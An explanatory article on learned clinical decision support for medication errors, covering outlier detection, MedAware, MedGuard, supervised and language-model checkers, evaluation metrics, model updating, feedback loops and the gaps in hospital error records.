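# Clinical decision support that learns from hospital data, and the risk that it learns from its own effects

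## What is clinical decision support, and what does it learn from?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific warnings or advice at the time of a decision. For example, if a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient with a recorded allergy to it, a warning appears before the order goes through. A nurse might see a high-risk flag beside a patient's name on the ward list. In older systems, people wrote the conditions for each warning. Many newer systems use patterns that a computer has estimated from the records of past patients. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a 2025 national survey that 70% of American hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the likely course of their illness, and that 54% used AI for clinical decision support.

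The data come from the electronic health record, the hospital's digital record of orders, results, notes and outcomes. Two kinds of decision support rely heavily on it. Medication-safety systems check drug orders for wrong doses, dangerous combinations and similar mistakes. Early-warning systems estimate which patients are developing sepsis, or are deteriorating for another reason and may soon need intensive care. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

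### One prescription, from order to outcome

In 2019 a prescriber at Kyushu University Hospital in Japan ordered 40 mg a day of furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water, for a baby who weighed 0.46 kg. The dose was more than fourteen times the maximum. The hospital's pharmacists caught the error before dispensing the drug, and Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, list it as one of 31 such catches that year. Shermock, Shermock and Schepel (2023), in *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, describe how such an order moves through American and Finnish hospitals.

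The prescriber first enters the drug, dose, route and frequency in a structured form on a screen. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) credits computerised ordering with removing errors caused by bad handwriting and copying. The form also creates the first entry in the record. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes such entries in the 2008 to 2019 records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which the team prepared for researchers. One table gives the time of each order, another the prescription, and a third the pharmacy's details of the compound.

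Before the prescriber confirms an order, the software compares it with the patient's record (age, weight, kidney function, allergies, other drugs) and may show an alert. Because the alert comes before confirmation, the data can include alerts with no order attached. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, a study of an emergency department, reports that this happens when a doctor reacts to an alert by choosing a different drug, which is counted as a separate order.

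The prescriber can also override the alert, rightly or wrongly, by proceeding despite it. Overrides are very common, partly because of alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many. Some hospitals ask for a reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals could choose from a menu of eleven reasons or type their own. They chose nothing for 37.7% of overridden alerts. The most common choice, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which explains little, and about two thirds of the few typed reasons were gibberish such as "Gjgfh". The system in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* collected no reasons, so the clinicians who later reviewed its alerts needed a category for cases they could not decide.

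A pharmacist may then review the order. In American hospitals, pharmacists review nearly every order before the drug reaches the patient, with exceptions for emergencies. Shermock and colleagues found that pharmacists at Helsinki University Hospital mostly checked selected orders afterwards, in some units and on weekdays, though the hospital had begun to introduce checks in advance. The information that pharmacists add to the record also varies. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for blood thinners developed at a South Korean hospital where pharmacists review all medication orders and document each intervention with a structured reason.

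The furosemide order stopped at this step. An order that passes goes to the ward, where a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug. The Boston data record each administration in its own row, separate from the prescription, so a researcher can see when a doctor ordered a dose that the patient never got. These records have gaps before 2016, when the hospital finished installing the scanners. The outcome is recorded piece by piece, in laboratory results, vital signs, notes, diagnosis codes and sometimes a date of death. Trained coders assign the diagnosis codes from signed notes, for billing. The data include deaths only up to one year after the patient's last discharge.

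None of the tables that Johnson and colleagues describe contains alerts or overrides. Someone who trains a model on these data can see what doctors ordered and what nurses gave, but cannot tell directly whether a warning changed an order.

### Written rules and learned patterns

A rule-based system issues warnings when conditions written by people are met. For the Kyushu baby, the rule might be to alert if the daily dose exceeds the maximum for the patient's weight. Nagata and colleagues report figures that imply a maximum of about 2.8 mg a day at 0.46 kg. The order was for 40 mg, so the rule would trigger an alert, and anyone could see why. But somebody has to know the limit before writing the rule, and drug labels do not always give doses for children.

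A learned model issues warnings according to patterns estimated from past records. Nagata and colleagues built one for furosemide from 3,366 of their hospital's own prescriptions, each reduced to the patient's age, the patient's weight and the daily dose. They did not tell the computer which prescriptions were wrong. They assumed that nearly all were right and used a method, the one-class support vector machine, that draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. A new prescription *x* gets the score

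$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i-x\rVert^2}-\rho$$

Each *x<sub>i</sub>* is a past prescription. The exponential term is close to 1 when the new prescription resembles *x<sub>i</sub>* and close to 0 when it does not, and γ controls how quickly the term falls as the two prescriptions become less alike. Training sets the weights α and the cut-off ρ so that, in this system, at most about 1% of past prescriptions fall outside the boundary. If the score is negative, the new prescription is not similar enough to past ones, and the system flags it.

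The model flagged the baby's 40 mg dose but missed another furosemide error, a dose of 0.25 mg a day for a 13-year-old who weighed 30 kg. That was about a fiftieth of the minimum, and a written minimum would have caught it. A likely reason for the miss is that, on a scale wide enough to include adult doses, 0.25 mg is close to the small doses that some patients properly receive. When the researchers tested the furosemide model further with invented errors, it caught 93% of doses at twice the maximum but only 25% of doses at a tenth of the minimum. Across all 21 drugs in the study, the models caught 27 of the 31 real errors.

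The model did worst on phenobarbital, a sedative that also controls seizures, catching only 70% of the invented overdoses. Doctors at Kyushu often prescribe it outside the published range, especially for small children, and monitor the drug closely when they do. Almost 10% of the phenobarbital prescriptions in the training data exceeded the maximum, so the model treated high doses as fairly normal. Unlike a written limit, which doesn't change with what doctors prescribe, a model of this type learns what is normal from local habit, so it can learn to treat a common mistake as normal.

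Hospitals can combine rules with a learned model. Jeong and colleagues built a system that has 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug interactions, alongside a learned model. If any rule fires, the order gets a risk of 1. Otherwise, it gets the probability the model calculates.

### Training, labels and thresholds

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit past records. The Kyushu models needed only the prescriptions. Most prediction models also need a label, which is a recorded answer for the model to predict, such as "error" or "died". Jeong and colleagues trained theirs on 75,200 prescriptions for blood thinners from 2020. They labelled a prescription as an error if a pharmacist had intervened over its dose or units, a duplicated treatment or a safety problem that called for stopping the drug. That gave 812 errors, or 1.1%. Pharmacists'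 interventions are a close but imperfect measure of errors. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake nobody noticed went into the training data as a correct prescription.

Labels for early-warning systems are even harder to define. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, point out that a developer can define sepsis by billing codes, surveillance criteria, clinicians' notes or the treatment given, and that each choice produces a different model. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, describe a well-known early-warning system, Sepsis Watch at Duke University. Its developers used 86 variables from 50,000 patient records. The model recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes, and nurses on a rapid response team watch the results on a dashboard. Other hospitals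 send the same kind of score to a pop-up window, a ranked worklist or a pager.

The model's output is a number, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system alerts. Suppose that an early-warning system scores 1,000 patients, that 50 of them go on to develop sepsis, and that the threshold produces these (invented) results:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
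| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without it that the system flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About 70% of alerts are false, even though the system flags only 10% of patients without sepsis, because those patients far outnumber the patients with sepsis. If 10 patients had developed sepsis instead of 50, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 7%. Lowering the alert threshold would catch some of the 10 missed patients but add to the 95 false alerts.

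AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the threshold and cannot be calculated from the table alone. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient from the 50 a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the 950, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can have a high AUC and a low positive predictive value. In a check of 466 prescriptions at the hospital where Jeong and colleagues developed their system, the AUC was 0.916. The system flagged all 12 errors but also flagged 76 prescriptions that needed no intervention, so its positive predictive value was 13.6%.

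AUC also doesn't show calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will develop sepsis. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.9 that adds ten percentage points to the risk of every low-risk patient. A patient whose true risk is 0.1% would get a prediction of 10.1% and, if the hospital treats patients at 10%, would be treated despite having almost no risk. Of the 56 models in clinical use that they reviewed, developers had checked the calibration of only 18 during development and internal testing.

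### Frozen, periodic and continuous updating

Because medicine changes, a model trained on 2020 records may fit 2026 patients badly. Retraining means estimating the model's parameters again with newer records. In *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices*, Otokiti, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe updates that range from a simple form of recalibration to refitting the whole model from scratch. This recalibration shifts every prediction up or down to match a new rate of disease, without changing how patients are ranked.

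A frozen model keeps the same parameters for as long as the hospital uses it. A periodically retrained model gets new parameters at intervals. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*, a review from December 2025, mentions a proposal to retrain or recalibrate every year. A continuously updated model changes its parameters as new cases come in. Sepsis Watch uses new measurements to make new predictions every five minutes, but this cycle does not retrain the model.

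Hospitals normally use frozen models. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, write that developers typically lock a model's parameters at deployment, and that they know of few cases of periodic updating. Saelmans and colleagues found that hospitals or developers had updated 7 of the 56 models, four by recalibration, two by deleting predictors and one by a method that wasn't given. The true share could be higher, because a hospital or vendor that retrains a model has little reason to publish the fact, and the search ended in January 2024. Still, Abdelqader and colleagues, writing in August 2026, say that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, let alone updated.

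*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026, contrasts medicine with other industries, where planning for retraining is standard practice. Rosenthal and colleagues want systems built on language models to keep learning after deployment from sources including patients' outcomes and clinicians' feedback, although they accept that the dangers may outweigh the benefits in some high-risk uses.

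Any such update needs new records, and once a model is in use, those records come from wards that already use it. Jeong and colleagues retrained their model once before its final tests, adding 435 prescriptions that pharmacists had reviewed while trying out an earlier version. These made up about 0.6% of the training data, probably too little to matter. A hospital that retrained every year on recent orders would soon be using mostly orders that an earlier version had screened. If an alert had led the Kyushu prescriber to correct the furosemide dose, the pharmacist would have found nothing wrong, and the records would have gained an ordinary prescription instead of one labeled as an error. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. The central question about decision support that learns from hospital data is what happens when the last model helped to produce the records that train the next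 one.

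## How do learned systems detect medication errors?

A large hospital has millions of past orders on file but no record of whether nearly all of them were right. So the first researchers to build learned error detectors mostly looked for outliers, meaning orders that doctors seldom write for patients in the same condition, and expected a fair share of them to be mistakes.

### Finding the unusual order

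In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013) tried the idea on the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. They trained their models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and tested them on those from 2005 and 2006.

The system first needs an estimate of what doctors usually do. The researchers took a snapshot of each patient's record at eight every morning and converted everything known by then into 9,282 numbers. These included the latest platelet count, how steeply it was falling, and the time since the last order for heparin, a drug that prevents clots. They paired each snapshot with what the doctors did over the next 24 hours, recorded as a yes or no for each of 407 drugs and 335 laboratory tests. They then trained a separate model for each drug and test to estimate the probability of a yes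 from the snapshot. Some decisions were hard to predict, so the researchers dropped every model with an AUC below 0.68, which removed about a third of the models for detecting a missing drug.

Next comes the score. If *x* is the patient's state and *y* is what the doctors did, the anomaly score is

$$\text{Anom}(x,y)=1-P(y\mid x)$$

Suppose that 95% of patients in a similar state get heparin and this patient does not. The model gives the doctors' decision a probability of 0.05, so the score is 0.95. But a decision that looked odd yesterday may make sense in the light of this morning's results. The system therefore scores the same decision again with the new snapshot and keeps the lower of the two scores:

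$$\text{Alert}(x_t,y_{t-1})=\min\left[\text{Anom}(x_{t-1},y_{t-1}),\ \text{Anom}(x_t,y_{t-1})\right]$$

If the result exceeds a threshold, the system alerts.

The Pittsburgh models used far more information about the patient's condition than the Kyushu furosemide model did, which matters because heparin is routine after heart surgery but dangerous in someone who is bleeding. But they covered only whether the patient got the drug, not the dose.

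Fifteen physicians judged 222 of the alerts, with three physicians judging each one. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought it was, and 121 alerts (55%) met that standard. The useful share was highest for alerts about missing laboratory tests, at 66%, compared with 49% for alerts that a drug should have been stopped and 40% for alerts that a drug was missing. It also rose with the alert's score, from 25% among the lowest-scoring alerts to 66% among the highest-scoring. The researchers deliberately picked more of the high-scoring alerts, so the useful share of all 4,870 candidate alerts would probably be smaller. The physicians often disagreed, and two of them gave the same verdict on between 59% and 80% of alerts, depending on the pair.

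One good alert concerned a patient who took levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before surgery. The hospital ordered it for one week, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order. A bad alert recommended heparin for a patient two days after heart surgery. That would normally be right, but this patient was back in the operating theatre with persistent bleeding. The bleeding was recorded only in the doctors' written notes, which the system didn't use.

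### MedAware

The Israeli company MedAware developed a commercial product that uses outlier detection to look for prescription errors. Nagata and colleagues believe it was the first commercial system to use machine learning for this purpose. According to *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors* (Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues, 2020), the software models which patients are likely to receive each drug and in what circumstances, then flags prescriptions that fall far outside that pattern. The company has not disclosed the details of the algorithm.

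It has three main types of alert. A clinical outlier is a drug that doesn't fit the patient. If a doctor picked the wrong menu item and ordered a diabetes drug for someone with no sign of diabetes, the software would find few similar patients among the drug's past recipients. A time-dependent irregularity arises when a drug no longer suits the patient's condition. For example, a potassium supplement that was appropriate on Monday may be dangerous by Wednesday if a blood test then shows high potassium. A dosage outlier is a dose far from what similar patients get, such as the Kyushu baby's 40 mg of furosemide. Leviatan and colleagues studied the system's alerts at Sheba Medical Center, a 1,900-bed hospital in Israel. About 44% depended on a laboratory result, 34% were dosage outliers and 16% were mismatches between patient and drug.

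Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, ran the software on the records of 747,985 American outpatients, and it produced 15,693 alerts. Reviewers read 300 of the patients' charts and judged that about 75% of the alerts for those patients pointed to possible errors.

*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (Rozenblum et al., 2020) used outpatient records from two academic medical centres to test whether such alerts added anything to the ones that hospitals already had. The software generated 10,668 alerts, and the existing system would not have produced 68.2% of them. In a random sample of 300, 92% were accurate according to the coded data, but only 79.7% were clinically valid. An alert can agree with every coded field and still be wrong about the patient, as the heparin case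 in Pittsburgh showed. The researchers estimated that the alerts might have prevented harm costing more than $60 per alert, though they could not observe which errors would have hurt someone.

MedCity News, which covers the health-care business, reported that MedAware had no part in the design or funding of this evaluation. It also reported 747,985 patient encounters, the same number as in the 2017 evaluation. The two evaluations therefore probably used much the same records, so the second confirms the first less strongly than a test on new records would. Rozenblum told the outlet that the algorithm had improved between the two evaluations. The comparison with the existing system gives the share of MedAware's alerts that the older system would have missed, but not the share of the older system's correct alerts that MedAware would have missed.

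Both evaluations used old records, so no doctor saw the alerts. Segal and colleagues ran the software live on one ward at Sheba for 16 months, alongside the hospital's existing alerts. Nagata and colleagues report 282 alerts across 78,017 prescriptions, after which doctors stopped or changed 135 prescriptions. The ward's own staff judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid and 80% useful. About 60% of the alerts came after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed, so a check that runs only at ordering would have missed them.

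This test was not fully independent of MedAware. *Sheba Medical Bolsters Patient Safety Practices With MedAware®'s Medication Safety Platform*, a company press release carried by BioSpace, quotes Segal on how the ward's team worked with MedAware to tune the software to Sheba's patients and prescribing habits.

The results look very good beside those of older systems, but one comparison needs care. Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues (2026), whose team includes a Sheba physician, write in *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than Sheba's rule-based system and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure makes sense only as a rate per alert. *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients* (2017) covers rule-based alerts in 18 departments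 of Israel's largest tertiary hospital in 2013. In those departments, 37.1% of prescriptions triggered an alert and doctors accepted 5.3% of those alerts, which comes to about 2% of all prescriptions. On the MedAware ward, doctors changed 0.17% of prescriptions. The wards and years differ, and some of the accepted alerts may have been trivial. Still, the rule-based system seems to have changed more prescriptions in total, while interrupting doctors about a hundred times as often.

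### Why reviewing alerts cannot give sensitivity

None of these evaluations measured how many errors MedAware misses. Reviewers read only the orders it flagged, which is enough to calculate positive predictive value. To calculate sensitivity, they would also have needed to count the errors among the orders it did not flag.

The Sheba trial's published alert counts don't show what share of errors the system caught. If 85% of the 282 alerts were valid, the system caught about 240 problems. It raised no alert on the other 77,735 prescriptions. If one in a thousand of those contained an error, the system missed about 78 and its sensitivity was about 75%. If one in fifty did, it missed about 1,555 and its sensitivity was about 13%. Even a small check of unflagged prescriptions would help distinguish these cases. In a random sample of 300, a pharmacist would expect to find six errors in the second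 case and probably none in the first.

MedAware may catch only a small share of medication errors. At Sheba, it flagged 3,738 of 1,652,896 orders, or 0.23%, while earlier studies cited by Leviatan and colleagues found errors in 2% to 14% of prescriptions. Even if every flag was right and only 2% of orders contained errors, the system would have caught about 12% of them. The earlier studies may have counted minor errors that MedAware isn't designed to catch. But Leviatan and colleagues, whose work MedAware partly funded, accept that 0.23% is probably an underestimate of the true error rate.

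*Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. Among the studies that used outlier detection and similar methods that learn without labels, often more than 75% of alerts were correct, but none had systematically measured sensitivity, the share of all errors that a system detects. Even the real errors in the Kyushu test were all ones that pharmacists had already caught.

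### Matching drugs to diagnoses

MedGuard, from the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, relies on a simpler regularity in how most drugs are prescribed for certain diagnoses. Its developers used 1.3 billion prescriptions from Taiwan's national health insurance database, covering 23 million people over five years, to calculate how strongly each drug is associated with each diagnosis and with each other drug. They then compiled a table of acceptable pairs. When a doctor writes a prescription, the software looks up every drug on it. If neither the patient's diagnoses nor the other drugs justify one of them, the software alerts the doctor.

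Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, give the example of a prescription for azathioprine, an immune suppressant, with diagnoses of type 2 diabetes, a severe soft-tissue infection and insomnia. The software flags the drug because doctors in the database rarely prescribed it for any of these conditions. This check could catch a drug meant for another patient, or one with a similar name to the right drug, but not the right drug at ten times the right dose. Because the database reflects Taiwanese prescribing, the software may also suit hospitals elsewhere less well.

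Liu and colleagues, some of whom work for AESOP, followed MedGuard through 2023 in the outpatient clinics of a hospital in Taichung. The 44 doctors who used it wrote 438,558 prescriptions. The software flagged 10,006 of them (2.28%), and the doctors accepted its advice on 56.55% of those. That is a high rate for drug alerts, but doctors often accepted the advice without correcting a drug. This version of MedGuard suggests a diagnosis that would justify the prescription, and the doctor can add it to the record with a click. For amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, doctors accepted 92 of 146 suggestions, and each time they added high blood pressure to the patient's diagnoses. The drug was presumably right and the record incomplete. Earlier work on MedGuard had also traced most of its flags to missing diagnoses.

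So the acceptance rate mainly measures how well MedGuard completes records, and gives little idea of how many wrong drugs it stopped. A doctor who has picked the wrong drug could also accept a plausible diagnosis without much thought, and the recorded diagnosis would then match the wrong drug. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group and don't report whether or how often this happened. Acceptance ranged from 97% in ophthalmology to none in rheumatology, and fell from 72% to 51% over the year.

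### Learning from pharmacists

Outlier detection and diagnosis matching both treat common practice as correct. A supervised model, which is trained on labelled examples, can learn that a fairly common order is wrong if somebody has marked it as wrong often enough. The South Korean system for blood thinners learned this way from pharmacists' interventions, as did an earlier system by Corny and colleagues that Nagata and colleagues describe.

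Corny's team gave the model information about each patient, such as age, weight and sex, and any alerts raised by the hospital's written rules. The label was 1 if a pharmacist had intervened and 0 if not. The training method, LightGBM, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it, and adds their outputs into a score. A pharmacist can then start with the patients who score highest. The model still uses the written rules' alerts, but it learns from past interventions which ones pharmacists act on.

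The team compared the results by F-measure, which combines positive predictive value (*P*) and sensitivity (*S*):

$$F=\frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

The new system scored 0.74 on a measure that is high only when both of its components are high, compared with 0.61 for the hospital's ordinary decision support. The test took place at a single site, according to the summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

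Hêche and colleagues found that nearly all work before 2021 used outlier detection and that supervised models became much more common afterwards. These supervised models typically had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.92. Their labels came from pharmacists' reviews, from queries about doses, and in one case from orders that doctors had cancelled, of which only about 70% were true errors. Since these labels leave out unnoticed errors, a high AUC partly measures how well the model predicts what staff would have caught anyway. Such a model can still save a pharmacist a lot of time. Few teams tested their models on new patients as they arrived, or in a second hospital.

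### Language models as prescription checkers

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, has already learned about a wide range of drugs from its training text, so a hospital does not need thousands of labelled errors to start using one. It could also read the written notes that the Pittsburgh system did not use. However, most tests so far have used invented or textbook cases.

Language models have improved quickly at detecting medication errors. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, cite a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 scored 5.23 for prescription review and licensed pharmacists scored 9.90. They tested 18 models released up to May 2025 on questions from pharmacists' training textbooks, covering 14 types of error, and gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals. The leading models equalled or beat the pharmacists on some of the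 tasks. But the pharmacists sat a two-hour closed-book exam, whereas at work they can look things up. Exam scores also do not give the rates of missed errors and false warnings on a ward, where nearly every order is fine. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RxSafeBench*, tested models on simulated consultations with hidden drug risks, which is a little closer to practice, and concluded that the models still needed better prompts and specialised training.

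There is little evidence on how well a pharmacist and a language model detect medication errors together. Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 test by Ong and colleagues that used 23 constructed cases containing 61 prescribing errors. In "copilot" mode, where a pharmacist worked with a model that could look up reference material, accuracy was 54.1%, or 33 of the 61 errors. This figure does not measure the rate of false warnings.

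The most informative test on real patients comes from general practice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model had to determine whether each patient's medication needed to change, identify the problem and recommend what to do. An experienced clinician then marked its answers.

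The model flagged every patient who had a problem (sensitivity 100%, 95% confidence interval 98.2% to 100%) and 16.9% of the patients who had none. The researchers had deliberately included many complicated patients, so false flags would make up a larger share of all flags in ordinary use. If one patient in ten had a problem, the same rates would produce 10 correct flags and about 15 false ones for every 100 patients.

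The model was better at recognising that something was wrong than at identifying all the problems and proposing a suitable response, which it did for only 46.9% of patients. Mistakes about context outnumbered mistakes of fact by six to one. For example, the model applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, was confident where the record was unclear, or misunderstood how the health service works in practice. Other models the team tried failed in similar ways. All the models received only coded data, so some of the missing context may have been in notes they were not given.

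The perfect sensitivity deserves some caution too, because one clinician did all the marking with the model's answers on the screen, and a reviewer who sees a list of problems may be slower to think of one that isn't on it. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient to estimate how far its answers had swayed the clinician. They could not simply have used the health service's own records as the answer key, because patients whose past medication reviews had recorded a problem were hardly more likely to have their drugs changed within three months than patients whose reviews had recorded none (30.8% against 30.2%).

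Language models may do more good as a check on clinicians than as a replacement for them. Normand and colleagues summarise a trial by Korom and colleagues of a "safety net" that used OpenAI's GPT-4o in 15 clinics in Nairobi. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. The researchers found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm, but the outcomes patients reported did not differ significantly between the two groups. The tool covered the whole consultation, so the trial did not isolate the effect of checking prescriptions.

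### What hospitals use now

The Pittsburgh and Kyushu models were research models that their developers tested on stored records, not on working wards. Outlier detection is still in use, however. In January 2026, Bonesteel and colleagues described MedAware as part of Sheba's current medication-safety programme, and MedAware announces on its website a partnership with Ballad Health, an American hospital group. Nagata and colleagues mention NoHarm.ai, an online service that screens hospitals' prescriptions for non-standard ones. MedGuard was in daily use in Taichung throughout 2023.

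These are exceptions, though. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most decision support for prescribing still follows written rules. Language models are at an earlier stage in this field. Only one of the 22 studies that Hêche and colleagues reviewed used one, as a proof of concept. Normand and colleagues think the failures they found need fixing before such a system is safe to use.

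## What do hospital records of errors leave out?

A model trained on labelled errors learns only from those that somebody noticed and recorded, and each way of recording errors picks up some kinds far more often than others. If the recorded errors were a random sample of all errors, the model would underestimate how common errors are but could still learn which orders are most likely to be wrong.

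### Four sources of labels

Most hospitals have an incident reporting system, which staff can use when something goes wrong. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) compared staff reports with a much more thorough count at two Australian children's hospitals. The researchers audited 7,785 patient records and found 11,302 clinical prescribing errors. Staff had reported 36 of them, or about 3 in every 1,000. The researchers also watched nurses give 5,137 doses and counted 2,883 clinical errors, 144 of which harmed a child. Staff had reported none of these, so a model trained on the reports would learn nothing about them.

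One reason for the gap is that staff often don't regard what happened as reportable. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general, covers harm of all kinds to hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems missed 49% of the events, and that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Severe events were no more likely to be recorded than temporary ones.

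Pharmacists' corrections should capture more errors, because checking orders is part of a pharmacist's job. But at the children's hospitals, staff of all kinds detected only 26.1% of the potentially serious prescribing errors, so pharmacists there probably caught no more than about a quarter. The true share could be somewhat higher if some corrections weren't noted in the patients' records. Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* raises this possibility about a similar audit in Sydney. Leviatan and colleagues point out that pharmacists also differ in what they class as an error. Some mistakes are also hard to spot from a pharmacy, because an ordinary dose of an ordinary drug may look fine even if the doctor had the wrong patient's record open.

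Another method is to search for drug orders that a clinician cancelled within 30 minutes and replaced within another 10, changing only one detail, such as the dose. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman, 2022) describes its use in a group of New York hospitals, where researchers telephoned the clinician within six hours to ask what had happened. They confirmed an error in 76.7% of dose changes, 85.2% of changes of route (by mouth or into a vein, for example) and 87.3% of changes of frequency. In the other cases, the clinician had usually changed their mind, received new information or switched to a product that the pharmacy stocked.

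This method finds far more errors than voluntary reporting. American hospitals reported an average of nine wrong-patient orders a year to a national database. Automatic searches find 85 to 88 per 100,000 orders, which would be about 850 a year in a hospital that processes a million. The searches also find errors that pharmacists rarely see, since the ordering clinicians themselves caught 93% of the confirmed wrong-patient orders. Pharmacists and other colleagues caught many of the errors in dose, route and frequency.

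However, the search cannot find a mistake that nobody notices within half an hour, so most of its labels are near misses. *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* reports 151 wrong-patient orders among 293,039 orders for scans that involve radiation. Clinicians cancelled 148 in time, and three reached the patient. Presumably, neither group includes wrong-patient scans that nobody noticed.

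Chart review, in which trained reviewers read the whole record, comes closest to a full count of prescribing errors, and researchers use it to judge the other sources. It is too laborious to do for every patient, and it misses most mistakes in giving drugs, which is why Li's team had to watch the nurses. The count also depends heavily on the definition of an error. In *What are incident reports telling us?*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015) found 12,567 prescribing errors in 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals, but rated only 539 (4.3%) as likely to harm a patient. A model trained on all of these errors would learn mostly from ones not rated as likely to cause harm.

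### How errors drop out of the records

For an incident report to exist, someone must make an error, someone must notice it, and someone must report it. The chance that a given order ends up in the records as an error is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{recorded})=P(\text{error})\times P(\text{detected}\mid\text{error})\times P(\text{reported}\mid\text{detected})$$

The two Australian audits measured each step.

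| Type of error | Found by audit | Detected by staff | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially serious, children's hospitals (Li and colleagues) | 2,224 | 580 (26.1%) | 25 (4.3% of those detected) |
| Likely to cause harm, Sydney hospitals (Westbrook and colleagues) | 539 | 118 (21.9%) | 7 (5.9% of those detected) |
| Caused actual harm, children's hospitals (Li and colleagues) | 40 | 7 (17.5%) | 4 (57% of those detected) |

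Staff missed most of the serious errors and reported few of those they noticed. They were no better at detecting prescribing errors that had harmed a child. They seem to have been much more willing to report these errors, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

Error records can mislead a model when wards differ in how many errors their staff notice and report. Suppose two wards each write 5,000 orders a year and make 50 errors. On the first ward, staff notice half of the errors and report 80% of those, so 40% of the errors, or 20, enter the records. On the second, they notice a quarter and report 40% of those, so 10%, or 5, enter the records. A model trained on these records would learn that an order from the first ward is four times as likely to be wrong, when the only difference is that its staff are more observant and more candid. Leaving the ward out of the model's inputs may not help,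 because the model could infer it from the drugs each ward tends to use.

Collecting more data would not solve the problem. Ten years of records would show 200 errors on one ward and 50 on the other, which is the same ratio with more apparent certainty. Testing the model on new records from the same wards would not help either. A score based only on the ward would have an AUC of about 0.65 against the recorded errors, which looks modestly useful, but exactly 0.5, or chance, against all the errors that occurred.

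Westbrook and colleagues found a similar pattern at two hospitals in Sydney. The one with more incident reports had the lower rate of prescribing errors at audit, so ranking the hospitals by their reports would have put them in the wrong order.

### The difference between unusual and wrong

An outlier detector such as MedAware doesn't need error labels, so it doesn't depend on how openly staff report errors. But because it treats common practice as correct, it can miss common mistakes and flag rare treatments that are appropriate.

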